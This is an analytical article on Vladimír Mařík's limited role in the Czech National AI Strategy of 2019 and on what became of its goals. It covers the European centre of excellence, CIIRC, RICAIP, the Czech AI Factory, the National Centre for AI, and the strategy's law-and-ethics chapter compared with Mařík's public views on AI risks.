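# Vladimír Mařík and the Czech National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2019

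## The 2019 strategy and Mařík's part in preparing it

The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of the Czech Republic (NAIS) is a government plan for AI in research, business, education and law. The Czech government adopted it on 6 May 2019. The Ministry of Industry and Trade wrote the text and coordinated its implementation, with help from other ministries, companies and academic researchers. The researchers included Vladimír Mařík, then the provisional head of AICZECHIA, a national platform of academic AI researchers founded in January 2019.

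Mařík is a professor of control engineering at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) who works on AI for industry. TA ČR's *prof. Ing. Vladimír Mařík, DrSc., dr. h. c* (2020), a CV from the Czech Technology Agency, on whose research council he sat, gives the main dates of his career. He graduated from CTU in 1975, became a professor in 1990, formed the university's Department of Cybernetics in 1999 and ran it until 2013. That year he became the first director of CTU's new Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics and Cybernetics (CIIRC), and in 2018 he became its scientific director. He had some experience of national technology policy before 2019. Between 2014 and 2016 the Czech Republic prepared its own concept of Industry 4.0, a German term for manufacturing run by networked machines, data and AI. In CIIRC CTU's *Interview with the Scientific Director prof. Vladimír Mařík*, given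 for the institute's tenth anniversary, he recalled that the Czech concept was broader than the German one because it covered social effects, transport and healthcare, and said CIIRC had contributed substantially to it.

### From the Commission's request to adoption

On 7 December 2018 the European Commission issued its Coordinated Plan on AI (*Koordinovaný plán v oblasti umělé inteligence*) and called on member states to write national strategies. According to the Czech government's published 2019 strategy, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice*, member states had until the middle of 2019, and their strategies were to include investment measures and implementation plans.

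Three days after the Commission's plan, a Czech team finished a study commissioned by the Office of the Government. Faťun, Kučera and colleagues (2018), in *Výzkum potenciálu rozvoje umělé inteligence v České republice*, found that public research was strong and covered the whole field, but that private firms were hiring away its people in large numbers and few established foreign researchers came to replace them. State grants for AI projects had roughly doubled in ten years, to 260 million crowns in 2017, although no grant programme was specifically for AI. The team called a national strategy the first step. The ministry later used the study as the template for the strategy, but Mařík is not among the study's fourteen authors. The three from CTU worked at the AI centre of the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, and the study mentions CIIRC only as one of several new centres doing applied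 research.

In mid-January 2019, Technický týdeník (2019) reported, the AI platform of the Confederation of Industry signed a memorandum with the ministry, the Office of the Government and the government's commissioner for digitalisation that guaranteed the confederation a part in preparing the strategy. Milena Jabůrková, the confederation's vice-president, said that the platform would concentrate on regulatory proposals, ethics, education and access to data. AICZECHIA, which was founded on 16 January, was not a party to the memorandum.

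The government then formally ordered the ministry to write the strategy, with a deadline of 30 April. One entry in the strategy's list of source documents gives two dates for this step: 28 February for the government taking note of the study, and 28 January for resolution no. 82, which contained the order. The January date is almost certainly right, because no. 82 must fall between resolution no. 24, which the same list dates to 11 January, and no. 104, dated 4 February. It also fits a presentation of the study's findings at the Office of the Government on 31 January, which the Czech research register records as *Prezentace výstupů analýzy očekávaných socioekonomických dopadů rozvoje AI v ČR* (2019). The February date was already in the ministry's March draft and remained in the final strategy.

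That draft, Ministerstvo průmyslu a obchodu's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* (2019), bears the date 18 March. It already had the seven chapters, the three time horizons and the acknowledgements of the final version. What changed in the seven weeks before adoption was mostly who would be in charge and how firm the promises were:

- The AI Committee, the body meant to oversee the strategy, grew from 13 seats to 20.
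- The planned European centre of excellence, a research centre in Prague, was to grow out of an association called Prague.ai in the draft. In the final text a consortium of academic institutions was to run it.
- The draft had a target of 40 graduates by 2027 from a new English-language doctoral programme in AI. The final text has only "first graduates" by that year.

The government approved the strategy on 6 May, well before the Commission's deadline. In the Government of the Czech Republic's *Czech Republic is heading the elite while introducing the AI strategy* (2019), the prime minister, Andrej Babiš, presented it as part of his campaign to win a European "super hub" for AI. CzechInvest (2019), the state investment agency, wrote that the country would now try to host one of four planned European research centres by 2021.

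### How the strategy works

The ministry took the chapter structure from the Commission's Coordinated Plan. Each chapter has a responsible state body and a second body, usually with expertise in the subject, that shares the responsibility.

| Chapter | Responsible body | Shares responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Research and development | Ministry of Industry and Trade | Council for Research, Development and Innovation |
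| 2. Research funding, investment and the AI ecosystem | Ministry of Industry and Trade | CzechInvest |
| 3. AI in industry, services and public administration | Ministry of Industry and Trade | AI platform of the Confederation of Industry |
| 4. Education and lifelong learning | Ministry of Education | Council of Economic and Social Agreement |
| 5. Labour market and social system | Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs | Council of Economic and Social Agreement |
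| 6. Law, ethics, consumer protection and security | Office of the Government | Institute of State and Law, Academy of Sciences |
| 7. International cooperation | Office of the Government | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

Each chapter covers the current situation, then goals for 2021, 2027 and 2035, and then a list of tools. The ministry timed the goals mainly to the EU's budget periods and meant them as concrete measures that the state could complete by the stated year. Many of the specific-sounding commitments, such as financial support for keeping researchers in the country, are tools, which have no deadlines, so no one can check afterwards whether they were met on time. The strategy did not change the ministries' legal powers, so the ministry could coordinate the others but had no new authority over them.

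The government planned to supervise the strategy through a yearly progress report, with a proposal to revise the goals after 2021. It also planned the AI Committee and a commissioner within the ministry for the European AI centres. The committee was to include ministers' deputies, heads of state agencies and outside representatives, while a four-member executive committee handled daily business. The text is inconsistent about the chair. One passage names the deputy minister for digitalisation, while the list of members and the summary name the deputy prime minister, who was also the minister of industry and trade. The deputy minister was the chair in the March draft, so the first passage is probably left over from that version.

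The strategy has seven chapters and three overarching aims, which together were supposed to make the country a European model for AI. The Czech government wanted, first, to concentrate excellent research on responsible and trustworthy AI, especially in fields where people and machines interact. The second aim was to support the digital transformation of the economy, above all in small and medium-sized firms and start-ups. The third was to spread the opportunities and gains evenly across society through retraining and rules against discrimination. The March draft had been bolder about research and wanted the Czech Republic to become one of the European and world leaders in chosen fields, including cybersecurity, advanced manufacturing and robotics.

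### What Mařík did in the drafting

The evidence for Mařík's involvement rests almost entirely on AICZECHIA's part in the strategy. In the acknowledgements, the ministry thanks the "whole academic team" and private-sector representatives who had gathered in the expert platforms Prague.ai, AICZECHIA and the AI platform of the Confederation of Industry, but it thanks no individual by name. The March draft has the same wording, so AICZECHIA had made at least part of its contribution within two months of its founding.

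Two statements from the academic side give a little more detail. AICZECHIA held its first plenary meeting on 21 March 2019, three days after the date of the draft, and CTU in Prague (2019) described the platform in its report of the meeting as the ministry's partner in preparing the national action plan for AI. On 14 May, Mařík (2019) wrote in *AI Research & Know-How Transfer in the Czech Republic*, a set of slides for a talk in English, that AICZECHIA brought together 41 leading specialists and was "strongly engaged" in preparing the strategy. Both sources had an interest in the platform's standing, and neither gives an example of what the platform did. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform also lists AICZECHIA among the strategy's main stakeholders, but its list matches the acknowledgements almost word for word, so it adds no independent support.

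If the AICZECHIA platform influenced the strategy's text, the appendix is the most likely place to see it. By March AICZECHIA had compiled figures on Czech academic AI, including almost 900 people in research and operating costs of more than 900 million crowns in 2018. The appendix has similar tables, which list 1,014 research staff, 366 of them at CTU, and break down funding by institution. AICZECHIA's count may have fed into these tables, but this is only a reasonable guess, because the totals differ and the ministry credits the mapping behind the chapters to the Confederation of Industry's platform.

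There is even less evidence of Mařík's personal influence. None of these documents links a passage of the strategy, a drafting meeting or a proposal to him. The Commission's plan already explains the strategy's choice of chapters, including those on schools and jobs, and the 2018 study, which he did not write, had covered education and the labour market at length. The strategy's resemblance in breadth to the Industry 4.0 concept he was proud of is therefore weak evidence of his influence. The Government of the Czech Republic credited only one person with the work, Petr Očko, the deputy minister for digitalisation and innovation, "who prepared the strategy with his team". Mařík took part as the head of a consulted platform, and the evidence does not support calling him the strategy's author or one of its authors.

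### Promoting it, and the call for one voice

Mařík's role after adoption is much better documented. In the talk of 14 May, eight days after the government's vote, he spoke of the Czech government's "deep interest" in robotics and AI research and summarised the strategy in two points. He said the country wanted to become a strong stakeholder in European AI research and to build a European AI centre. Both points belong to the first of the three aims. He left out small firms, retraining and legal safeguards, which is understandable in a talk about research and know-how transfer that closed with an invitation to partners to work with CIIRC. He also said the centre would be created in cooperation with CTU, which the government had not written, and pointed to CIIRC and the Faculty of Electrical Engineering there.

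Two days after the talk, CTU, Charles University, the Academy of Sciences and the city of Prague publicly launched prg.ai, which appears in the strategy as Prague.ai. CTU in Prague (2019) reported that the founders hoped to attract scientists from around the world and make Prague an AI centre of European significance. The country now had two academic platforms with overlapping ambitions, and CTU people were involved in both.

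AICZECHIA held its third plenary meeting at CIIRC on 17 June 2019. In its press release, *Potřebujeme, aby Česko vystupovalo v oblasti umělé inteligence jednotně, říká AICZECHIA* (2019), CIIRC ČVUT reported the members' view that the Czech Republic needed to speak with one voice on AI. They called this a basic condition for carrying out the strategy and thought it equally necessary for winning support from the EU and from CLAIRE and ELLIS, two European networks of AI laboratories. Veronika Kramaříková, who headed the ministry's strategy department, attended and agreed, adding that the country could not otherwise build the European centre of excellence. Nobody named a rival in the release, but the ministry had dropped Prague.ai as the basis of the centre only that spring, and it was a fair question who would now represent Czech research in Brussels.

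Mařík offered to step aside and proposed that a strong figure who could represent the whole scientific community take over the leadership. He suggested Jan Černocký of the Brno University of Technology. He said that he wanted the right consensus between basic and applied research, and between laboratories in Prague and those elsewhere. A chairman from Brno would have directly addressed the second concern. The release records the proposal but no vote on it. In the documents from these months, this is the clearest example of Mařík's own initiative. It came six weeks after the strategy was finished and concerned the organisation of Czech AI researchers.

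CIIRC ČVUT also described AICZECHIA, which by then had 42 members, as striving to become a respected academic partner of the government in carrying out the strategy. The published list of the AI Committee has seats for the vice-president of the Confederation of Industry who chairs the confederation's AI platform, a representative of universities (added by the ministry after the March draft), and the president of the Academy of Sciences, but none for AICZECHIA by name. AICZECHIA is also missing from the lists of cooperating bodies at the end of the seven chapters, where the industry platform appears four times.

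Mařík may also have been eligible for the AI Committee seat reserved for a vice-chair of the Council for Research, Development and Innovation, the government's advisory body on research. He held that office at some point, according to an undated CIIRC CTU notice, *Vladimír Mařík was elected Vice-Chairman of the R&D Council*, and a later speaker biography, *Vladimir Marik*. Neither mentions the AI Committee, and there is no evidence that he ever sat on it.

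## The promised European centre of excellence and CIIRC's place in it

Chapter 1 of the 2019 strategy is about research, and its main promise was a European centre of excellence in AI. Vláda ČR, the Czech government, gave itself until 2021 to set the centre up in Prague. Its main research goals were:

- By 2021: the European centre of excellence; a European testing centre, where companies could try out AI for advanced manufacturing or transport; fully working digital innovation hubs, which help firms test and adopt digital technology; and a place in European research networks such as CLAIRE and ELLIS.
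- By 2027: full integration of the centre with its partner laboratories, a finished network of hubs connected to it, and a 100 percent rise in publications in top journals.
- By 2035: a single system joining the centre, the testing centre and the hubs, with links to others across the EU, and a 300 percent rise in publications.

If both rises start from the 2019 level, Czech researchers would have to double their output in top journals by 2027 and quadruple it by 2035. But nobody can say with confidence whether the country is on course, because the strategy gives no base year or list of journals, and its appendix counts researchers and money but not papers.

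The centre is easier to check, although the wording is also inconsistent. The opening summary sets the goal of organising one of the networks of European centres of excellence from Prague, which is different from founding a centre. One of the 2021 goals, on space research, refers to the centre's "possible" creation. Babiš wrote in his foreword that he wanted research centres of European importance in 2020, the hundredth anniversary of the word "robot". In chapter 7, officials are to prepare arguments and a workshop in Brussels to win support for placing the centre in the Czech Republic, so the government had set a deadline for something that depended heavily on the EU.

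### Who would run the centre and pay for it

The ministry was to directly coordinate the academic consortium behind the centre, and the consortium was to cooperate with other Czech research centres and with partners in Central Europe. The government did not name the consortium's members. The ministry's commissioner for the European AI centres was to do the day-to-day work at home and in the EU.

The funding plan was much vaguer. Chapter 2 lists four sources of money for preparing the centre: the state's Digital Czechia programme, the City of Prague, the participating institutions and private partners. The strategy doesn't say how much this would cost. It contains no commitment on running costs either, only a general intention to make good use of EU programmes, including those for research and digital technology in 2021–2027.

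The City of Prague was also backing prg.ai. According to Charles University's *Praha chce přitáhnout experty na umělou inteligenci* (2019), prg.ai's founders gave themselves five years and wanted to help create 5,000 jobs. The institutions most likely to join the official consortium therefore had a second project to staff and fund.

### CTU's share of Czech AI research

The strategy does not mention CIIRC, though it does name IT4Innovations, the national supercomputing centre in Ostrava, and makes the centre's expansion a goal for 2027. CTU appears only in the appendix, which treats the university as a single unit.

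| | CTU | All institutions | CTU's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time posts in academic AI | 224.9 | 678 | 33% |
| Doctoral students | 143 | 416 | 34% |
| Researchers classed as excellent | 41 | 167 | 25% |
| Total funding (CZK million) | 380.9 | 946.4 | 40% |
| Funding from industry (CZK million) | 100.0 | 135.3 | 74% |

CTU was by far the largest player. Charles University came second in funding, with 113 million crowns, less than a third of CTU's total. These figures support Mařík's claim that the government would build the centre with his university, since a Prague consortium would probably not have been credible without CTU. CTU's lead was widest in money from companies and narrowest in researchers classed as excellent, though the appendix does not define "excellent".

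These figures do not show how large CIIRC was, because the appendix does not separate it from the Faculty of Electrical Engineering, which had its own AI centre. Mařík gave CIIRC's staff as 245 in May 2019, but that number cannot be compared with CTU's 224.9. It counts employees rather than full-time AI posts, and it covers eight research departments, some of them working on biomedical engineering and assistive technology. The industry figure seems to fit CIIRC better, since CIIRC had joint laboratories with Siemens, Škoda Auto and other manufacturers, but its share of the 100 million crowns is unknown.

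### Mařík's case for CIIRC

Mařík made a case for CIIRC that was missing from the strategy. In his slides of 14 May 2019, he wrote that CIIRC should be "the national – and later European" centre of excellence in its fields. He also presented a proposal, already in preparation, for a European centre of excellence called "AI in Manufacturing".

The proposal started from RICAIP, a project to connect test facilities for industrial production. Its four partners were CIIRC, Brno University of Technology, and two research centres in Saarbrücken, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and ZeMA. The EU had already approved the project, with a budget of about EUR 50 million. Its main idea was that robots and machines in different cities could work as one virtual test factory. A company could then develop and test a production process that runs across several sites before buying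 any equipment. Mařík wanted the four partners to be the core of the new centre and CLAIRE to choose ten more leading laboratories from across Europe. He listed Volkswagen, Airbus, Siemens, Bosch, ZF and Lego as supporters.

The rest of his case was about CIIRC's connections. CIIRC had what he called the only European digital innovation hub for AI in the country. It hosted CLAIRE's Central European office, and he described it as "instrumental" in organising ELLIS, which specialises in machine learning. Mařík called PRAIRIE, a French government initiative under the research institute INRIA, "our door to ELLIS". PRAIRIE had picked CIIRC as one of eight academic partners worldwide.

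The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a later country note, puts RICAIP's funding at EUR 48.47 million, close to his figure. The claims about the hub and the two networks come from CIIRC itself, and "instrumental" is vague. If these claims are right, the government had already partly met its 2021 goal of joining CLAIRE and ELLIS when it adopted the strategy.

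Mařík's centre also differed from the government's. The strategy describes a consortium under a Czech ministry, with research on security, defence and mobility as well as manufacturing. Mařík's version covered only manufacturing, and half of its core members were German. It was built around shared test facilities, which arguably made it closer to the European testing centre that the government had listed as a separate goal. This may have been good tactics, because a project with EU approval, German partners and industrial backers was a stronger proposal to take to Brussels than a consortium with no named members.

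He was speaking for an institute that stood to gain, and he did not discuss whether another Czech institution might be a better host. Five weeks later, at AICZECHIA's June meeting, he called for a consensus between basic and applied research and between Prague and the regions. He added in the CIIRC ČVUT press release that the country had good scientists and proven results, and that the task was to connect them in the best way.

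The two positions are partly compatible. Brno was one of RICAIP's four partners, so the May proposal reached beyond Prague. It offered much less to basic researchers, such as theorists at Charles University, because its topics included production planning, industrial robots and 5G on the factory floor. Mařík was willing to give up the leadership of AICZECHIA, but there is no sign that he offered to give up CIIRC's claim to the centre. The same press release promoted CIIRC's innovation hub as the only one for AI in the country.

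### What became of the European centre

The centre does not seem to have opened in the form the government promised. The OECD's list of the main Czech initiatives for bringing AI from the laboratory to the market includes CIIRC, RICAIP, a manufacturing test facility and the innovation hubs, but no European centre of excellence. The ministry's review at the turn of 2022 and 2023 found that some short-term research goals had not been met. The Czech government's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030*, which replaced the 2019 strategy in 2024, has six research goals, on subjects such as infrastructure, excellent scientists and the transfer of results into practice, but a European centre in Prague is not among them.

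The form of the EU's support is probably part of the explanation. The European Court of Auditors (2024) lists the EU's AI excellence centres as networks of centres, so a country could not simply win a new institute. A network headquartered in Prague would still have met the looser version of the goal in the strategy's summary, but there is no sign of one.

CIIRC took part in European research projects, including ELIAS, which has EUR 11 million from the European Commission for work on AI and sustainability, including climate analysis. According to *prg.ai newsletter #37*, CIIRC's teams were the only Czech scientists in it. This is a respectable result and fits the strategy's aim of deeper involvement in European networks, but it is much less than hosting the centre.

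### RICAIP and AI-MATTERS

RICAIP went ahead without the larger centre that Mařík wanted to build around it. In his foreword to RICAIP's annual report for 2022, Mařík, its principal investigator, wrote that the team had worked hard to finish installing equipment in Prague and Brno and that "nearly all of the proposed technologies have been delivered". The cover pages of RICAIP's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) show the web addresses of six institutions: the original partners, a Fraunhofer institute in Dresden and the Technical University of Ostrava. RICAIP's events in 2023 included a training course on a robot that uses hand tracking to pick parts out of a bin, and a visit from the deputy prime minister for digitisation.

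This is decent evidence that the test facilities exist, but weaker evidence of what companies have gained from them. The first public documents listed in *Research and Innovation Centre on Advanced Industrial Production*, the project's entry in the EU's CORDIS database, are about communication, administration and an internal grant scheme for young researchers. None of those would show whether production across linked sites works well enough for a manufacturer to adopt it.

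RICAIP did not result from the 2019 strategy. The OECD dates its start to 2016, and the EU had already approved its funding by the time Mařík gave his talk.

AI-MATTERS has a better claim to be the promised testing centre, or at least part of one. It is a European network of test sites for AI in manufacturing, where small and large companies can try new technology in realistic conditions before they deploy it. According to Brno University of Technology's *AI-MATTERS*, the project runs from January 2023 to the end of 2027 and has seven nodes and one satellite. The French research organisation CEA coordinates it from the Paris area. Three Czech universities take part, and the OECD gives the funding as EUR 3.98 million plus EUR 3.95 million directly from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The total is about a sixth of RICAIP's budget.

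The Czech Republic got a share in a European testing centre about two years late, with the headquarters in France. This outcome was indirectly linked to the 2019 strategy. The ministry had shaped the strategy partly so that the country could draw on Digital Europe, and had named a test facility for manufacturing as one of the options. But Digital Europe was an EU programme, and the Czech universities joined a foreign-led consortium.

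The OECD dates the Czech European Digital Innovation Hubs to 2023 and describes one at CTU for AI and high-performance computing and another for Industry 4.0. The Czech side paid EUR 8.93 million, half of the cost, and Digital Europe paid the other half. CIIRC's hub, which dates from 2019, was therefore an early start. The government wanted the hubs fully working by 2021, but their main funding came only later.

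### The Czech AI Factory

CIIRC is prominent in the two largest recent projects, both of which are national. A consortium led by the Technical University of Ostrava won the first, the Czech AI Factory, in 2025. An AI factory of this kind combines a supercomputer with services such as data management, software and expert advice for companies, researchers and public bodies.

IT4Innovations (2026), the Ostrava supercomputing centre that coordinates the project, held the launch on 12 May 2026 and put the budget at nearly CZK 1 billion (EUR 40 million). EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputing, and the Czech Ministry of Education each pay half. Roughly half the budget will go on buying and running a new supercomputer, KarolAIna, and the rest on services.

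The six partner institutions are Ostrava, CTU, Charles University, Brno University of Technology, the Institute of Organic Chemistry and Biochemistry of the Academy of Sciences, and INDRC, a private non-profit institute for research on neurodegenerative disorders. CIIRC is responsible for AI services in a wide range of applications and for cooperation with industry and its test facilities. One of the first applications is a voicebot that collects basic information from callers to the emergency number 112. IT4Innovations and Brno University of Technology developed it for the fire service, and it was already being tested at the launch.

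When the consortium won the contract, Mařík called the project "a huge tool" for transferring the results of AI research to industry and society. The remark appears in CIIRC CTU's *Vladimír Mařík speaks on Události ČT about Czech AI Factory*, a notice about his appearance on Czech Television's evening news. He spoke of the project as something that "has been created", although it had yet to start. His colleague Petr Kadera, head of a CIIRC department, spoke for the institute at the launch. Kadera was more specific, saying that the value lies in people who understand both AI and the sector that uses it, as well as in computing power.

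The AI Factory clearly fits the government's 2019 goal of expanding IT4Innovations by 2027 better than it fits the plan for a European centre of excellence, because the project is mainly about access to computing and services and is based in Ostrava. But the opportunity came from a European programme that did not exist in 2019, and IT4Innovations did not mention the 2019 strategy when it announced the launch.

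### The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence

CIIRC coordinates the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which is the closest it has come so far to the national role Mařík wanted for it. The Czech Technical University in Prague (2026) launched the centre at CIIRC on 22 April 2026. The centre is a research project, not a new institute, and its team plans nearly a hundred outputs and pilot projects in nine groups ranging from manufacturing and transport to medicine and security. Brno University of Technology's *National Center for Artificial Intelligence* gives the project's dates as 1 May 2026 to 31 December 2031.

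The Technology Agency of the Czech Republic provides almost CZK 400 million of the total budget of more than CZK 500 million through its SIGMA programme. Much of the rest comes from the industrial partners, and the large and medium-sized firms receive no subsidy. CTU counts 36 partners, including six universities, 25 companies, hospitals, municipal organisations and state institutions. One partner is prg.ai, which was once the intended basis of the European centre. CIIRC got the role in an open competition, in which the project was one of four winners among 19 applications.

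Mařík chairs the project's board, whose members include the rector of CTU and the government's representative for AI. At the launch he described the centre as "the foundation of a strong national AI ecosystem" and said that its added value lay in connecting capacities, sharing know-how and putting results into practice. He had made a similar point in June 2019 about connecting the good people and results that the country already had. All six universities take part and four of them are outside Prague, which partly provides the regional balance he had asked for. The centre does less for the balance between basic and applied research, since the Technology Agency awarded the money in a call for centres of applied research.

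The centre's principal investigator, Přemysl Šůcha, is less optimistic about the ecosystem. In the interview *Companies lack the courage to innovate* (CIIRC CTU, 2026), he said that cooperation between Czech universities and companies still does not work well, and he found fault with both sides. In his experience, many companies want a cheap software supplier, hesitate to share data about their processes, or drop a project when a foreign head office has to approve it. The government had wanted two pilot projects for transferring academic know-how by 2021 and five by 2027. If Šůcha is right, a few projects could not have been enough, and the new centre will face the same obstacles in delivering its hundred planned outputs.

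The centre fits one goal of the 2019 strategy, in which the government wanted stable research centres to grow by 2035 out of projects funded by the Technology Agency and the Czech Science Foundation. At the launch, however, CTU credited the SIGMA competition and did not mention the strategy, which the government had by then replaced. The Technology Agency's funding ends in 2031, so whether this becomes a stable centre depends on who funds it after that.

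## The strategy's chapter on law and ethics, and Mařík's views on regulation

Chapter 6 of the 2019 strategy, on law and ethics, was shared between the Office of the Government and the Institute of State and Law, a legal research institute of the Czech Academy of Sciences. The institute was to help organise a new expert platform on AI rules, and its director had a seat on the AI Committee. There is no evidence that Mařík or CIIRC had any part in this chapter.

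The government assumed that Czech law on AI would depend largely on international organisations, above all the EU, which was working on ethics guidelines and a legal framework friendly to innovation. This limited what a national strategy could promise. Of the fifteen goals for 2021, eight require an analysis or a public consultation, and few require changes to the law.

### Removing obstacles and protecting rights

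The main goals for 2021 were:

- an expert platform and forum, where academics, companies and non-governmental organisations would keep track of legal and ethical rules at home and abroad;
- an analysis of liability for harm caused by autonomous systems, both in trials and in normal use, with possible compulsory insurance;
- a study of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new technology under relaxed rules, and of the sectors where they would make sense;
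- an analysis of what stops AI developers from getting data, and public consultations on data ownership and on solutions such as data trusts, in which a trustee manages data for the people or firms that supply it;
- a public consultation, with an interactive questionnaire, on basic legal questions and on the EU's ethics guidelines.

The liability analysis was to focus particularly on systems that keep learning while in use. Such a system may behave differently a year after it is sold, which makes it harder to decide whether the manufacturer or the operator is to blame. Compulsory insurance could pay the victim before that is decided, much as car insurance does.

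In this chapter, the government aimed to remove legal obstacles to AI and give investors certainty while keeping a high level of protection for fundamental rights. The chapter pairs many of its goals for promoting AI with goals for protecting people. Officials were to make data easier to share, for instance with model contracts, and to analyse the risks of AI for privacy and personal data. By 2027 they were to cut the administrative burden on AI start-ups and strengthen consumer protection.

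The economic aim seems to have been stronger. The 2027 goals include ethical codes for individual industries, but the government described these as global good practice "for competitiveness in the field of AI". It also wanted to know whether Czech firms would suffer because ethical rules and access to data differ between the EU, the United States and China. The chapter has no rule for cases where the two aims conflict, such as when a developer needs hospital records that patients want to keep private. The closest thing is a system, planned for completion by 2027, for assessing the effects of laws and ethical rules. Its stated purposes are research, the use of AI, competitiveness and cybersecurity, but not rights.

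### Mařík on the dangers of AI in 2018 and 2024

Mařík explained his views on AI's dangers in two long interviews, one nine months before the strategy and the other almost five years after it. The first, *Zničí nás roboti?* (Bendová, 2018), was with the weekly magazine Reflex in August 2018. Bendová asked him whether she would live to see AI match human intelligence. He thought neither of them would, and said they should be glad.

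Mařík was most alarmed about weapons. He said that every general dreams of an autonomous system that can find and destroy the enemy, and he feared that people would not fully control such machines. He wanted humanity to stop and decide how much autonomy to allow them. He expected some people to carry on for profit, but believed that the danger was great enough to force a halt. He thought that using brain implants to help a paralysed patient walk was excellent, but that going beyond medicine was playing with fire, and that scientists would have to hit an "ethical wall" somewhere. He also thought that the internet was making public opinion increasingly easy to manipulate. When Bendová asked whether AI could cause people to lose their free society, he said that it could and that the process had already begun.

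He was much less worried about superintelligence, because scientists did not know how to build it and, in his view, were not heading towards it. He expected slow progress because chips could not shrink below the size of an atom and consciousness seemed to depend on living matter. Both are weak reasons, since programs can improve without smaller chips and solve hard problems without being conscious.

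By 6 March 2024 his tone was calmer. In an interview in Hospodářské noviny's *Budoucnost strojírenství* (2024), a newspaper supplement on engineering, he said he had just helped to finish a book called "Why not be afraid of artificial intelligence?" He compared AI to a better screwdriver, which can still put your eye out if you use it badly. The threats he now listed were more ordinary:

- cyberattacks, where the defenders are one or two steps behind the attackers;
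- the loss of privacy to platforms such as TikTok and Google;
- deepfakes, meaning faked videos, images and sound;
- energy use, which he thought hardly anyone discussed. He cited an Irish forecast that computing would take 32 percent of national consumption in 2027, three quarters of it for AI.

Mařík did not think that AI would cause lasting unemployment, because people would retrain, and he had said the same in 2018. CIIRC accurately summarised the interview as a warning about threats and a message that nobody need fear AI if people handle it correctly. An undated interview with Seznam.cz probably had a similar balance, judging by its title in CIIRC's *Vladimír Mařík in interview for Seznam.cz*, which includes the phrase "what to (not) be afraid of".

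His answer to the fear of losing control is less convincing. He told Hospodářské noviny that a machine can recognise and greet a person but is not aware of doing so, and that awareness would require living matter. In *When should we start to worry about AI?*, an undated notice from CertiCon, the software company whose board he chaired, he said that AI would not be conscious any time soon but would imitate consciousness very plausibly. But a machine does not have to be conscious to do harm that its operators cannot stop. The robotic soldiers he had feared in 2018 were dangerous without being conscious, and his 2024 list of threats did not include them.

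### Where he agrees with the chapter and where he differs

Mařík and the government both wanted the country to use AI widely and thought that the risks could be managed, but they differed on how.

Mařík was stricter than the government on deepfakes. He called them extremely dangerous and in effect already illegal, and said the law should classify them as a crime. The closest goal in chapter 6 is a legal framework, due by 2027, to protect people's privacy and personality rights when someone makes a "digital copy" of them. The government had spotted the problem early but did not propose criminal penalties.

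Mařík and the government also differed on whether law or ethics should come first. Mařík said in 2024 that the law had to step in and that ethics would then follow from it. The government relied more on voluntary rules, with a consultation on the EU's guidelines first and codes for each industry later. Putting law first suits deepfakes, where the harmful act is fairly easy to define. It suits new uses of AI less well, because lawmakers may not yet know what to prohibit, and a code of conduct can at least fill the gap. Mařík may not have meant this as a general principle, though, since he said it in a short answer about deepfakes and his "ethical wall" of 2018 did not depend on any law.

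Mařík considered education even more important than law. He wanted AI in the primary school curriculum and a public campaign to explain it, and he thought people's best protection was their own critical judgement about what to believe. Chapter 6, which covers the regulation and ethics of AI, includes public education only as a tool, with no deadline. His proposal would help with fake news and fraud, but it would do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm, who needs a right to challenge the decision.

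Mařík and the government disagreed most clearly about how well people understand AI. Mařík called AI's tools transparent and said that models come from "entirely comprehensible algorithms" applied to huge amounts of data. This is true of the training method, but engineers who understand how a model learns may still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. The government took this problem more seriously. It singled out self-learning systems in its liability analysis, planned a certified method for auditing AI, and named explainable AI among the country's research priorities.

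The chapter falls well short of what Mařík had asked for on weapons in 2018. In his foreword to the strategy, Babiš promised to ensure the safety of autonomous weapons, but chapter 6 only includes a goal of starting a dialogue among the security forces about possible uses of AI. It sets no limit on how much autonomy a weapon may have.

Much of chapter 6 is about removing legal obstacles, but Mařík said little about them. In 2024 he blamed weak state support and a lack of direction, not regulation, for holding Czech AI back.

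### His remarks on the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in all member states. Mařík mentioned it once in the 2024 interview, shortly before its final approval. He described it as an attempt to regulate the content of messages internationally and hoped it would pass in April.

This was a loose description. The Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) explains in its undated leaflet *AI Act v ČR* that people have a right to know when they are dealing with AI or looking at artificial content. The act also bans certain uses of AI, including hidden manipulation and social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour in a way that leads to discrimination. So it covers some of the dangers Mařík had named, but its main remedy for deepfakes is disclosure, which is milder than the criminal offence he wanted.

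His views on the act since it became law are harder to establish. On 27 March 2025 he sat on a conference panel that discussed, among other things, how to balance regulation and innovation. The moderator's report, *Zpráva z panelu "AI pro Česko, Česko pro AI"*, mentions that he stressed support for science but attributes no opinion on regulation to him. Judging by the summary in Čabáková's *Vladimír Mařík in interview Hovory Tatiany Čabákové, Český Rozhlas*, his Czech Radio interview, apparently from the same year, was about CIIRC's growth and funding. He discussed the regulation and certification of AI with another station, but CIIRC's undated notice, *Vladimír Mařík's big interview for Radio Universum*, lists only the topics.

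### What became of the chapter's goals

The AI Act largely replaced the chapter's plans for national rules. Czech officials then had to decide who would enforce the European rules, and they missed the deadline. According to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026), member states had to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025, but the Czech government ordered the necessary law only in May of that year. The ministry (MPO, 2026) announced on 9 November 2026 that the government had approved the bill. The bill still has to pass the Chamber of Deputies.

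The bill would move responsibility away from the bodies that led chapter 6. The ministry drafted it, and the main supervisor would be the Czech Telecommunication Office, which was only a cooperating body for the chapter in 2019. The Czech National Bank would supervise banks and insurers. The Office for Personal Data Protection would also have some supervisory duties, but it disputes its role and says it will not get enough money. The ministry estimates the cost at more than 207 million crowns for 2026 to 2028.

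The Institute of State and Law is not among the supervisors, but it still works on AI law. The Czech Academy of Sciences reported in *Naše zdraví v rukou umělé inteligence* (2026) that Eva Fialová of the institute was in charge of the legislation chapter of a European report on AI in healthcare.

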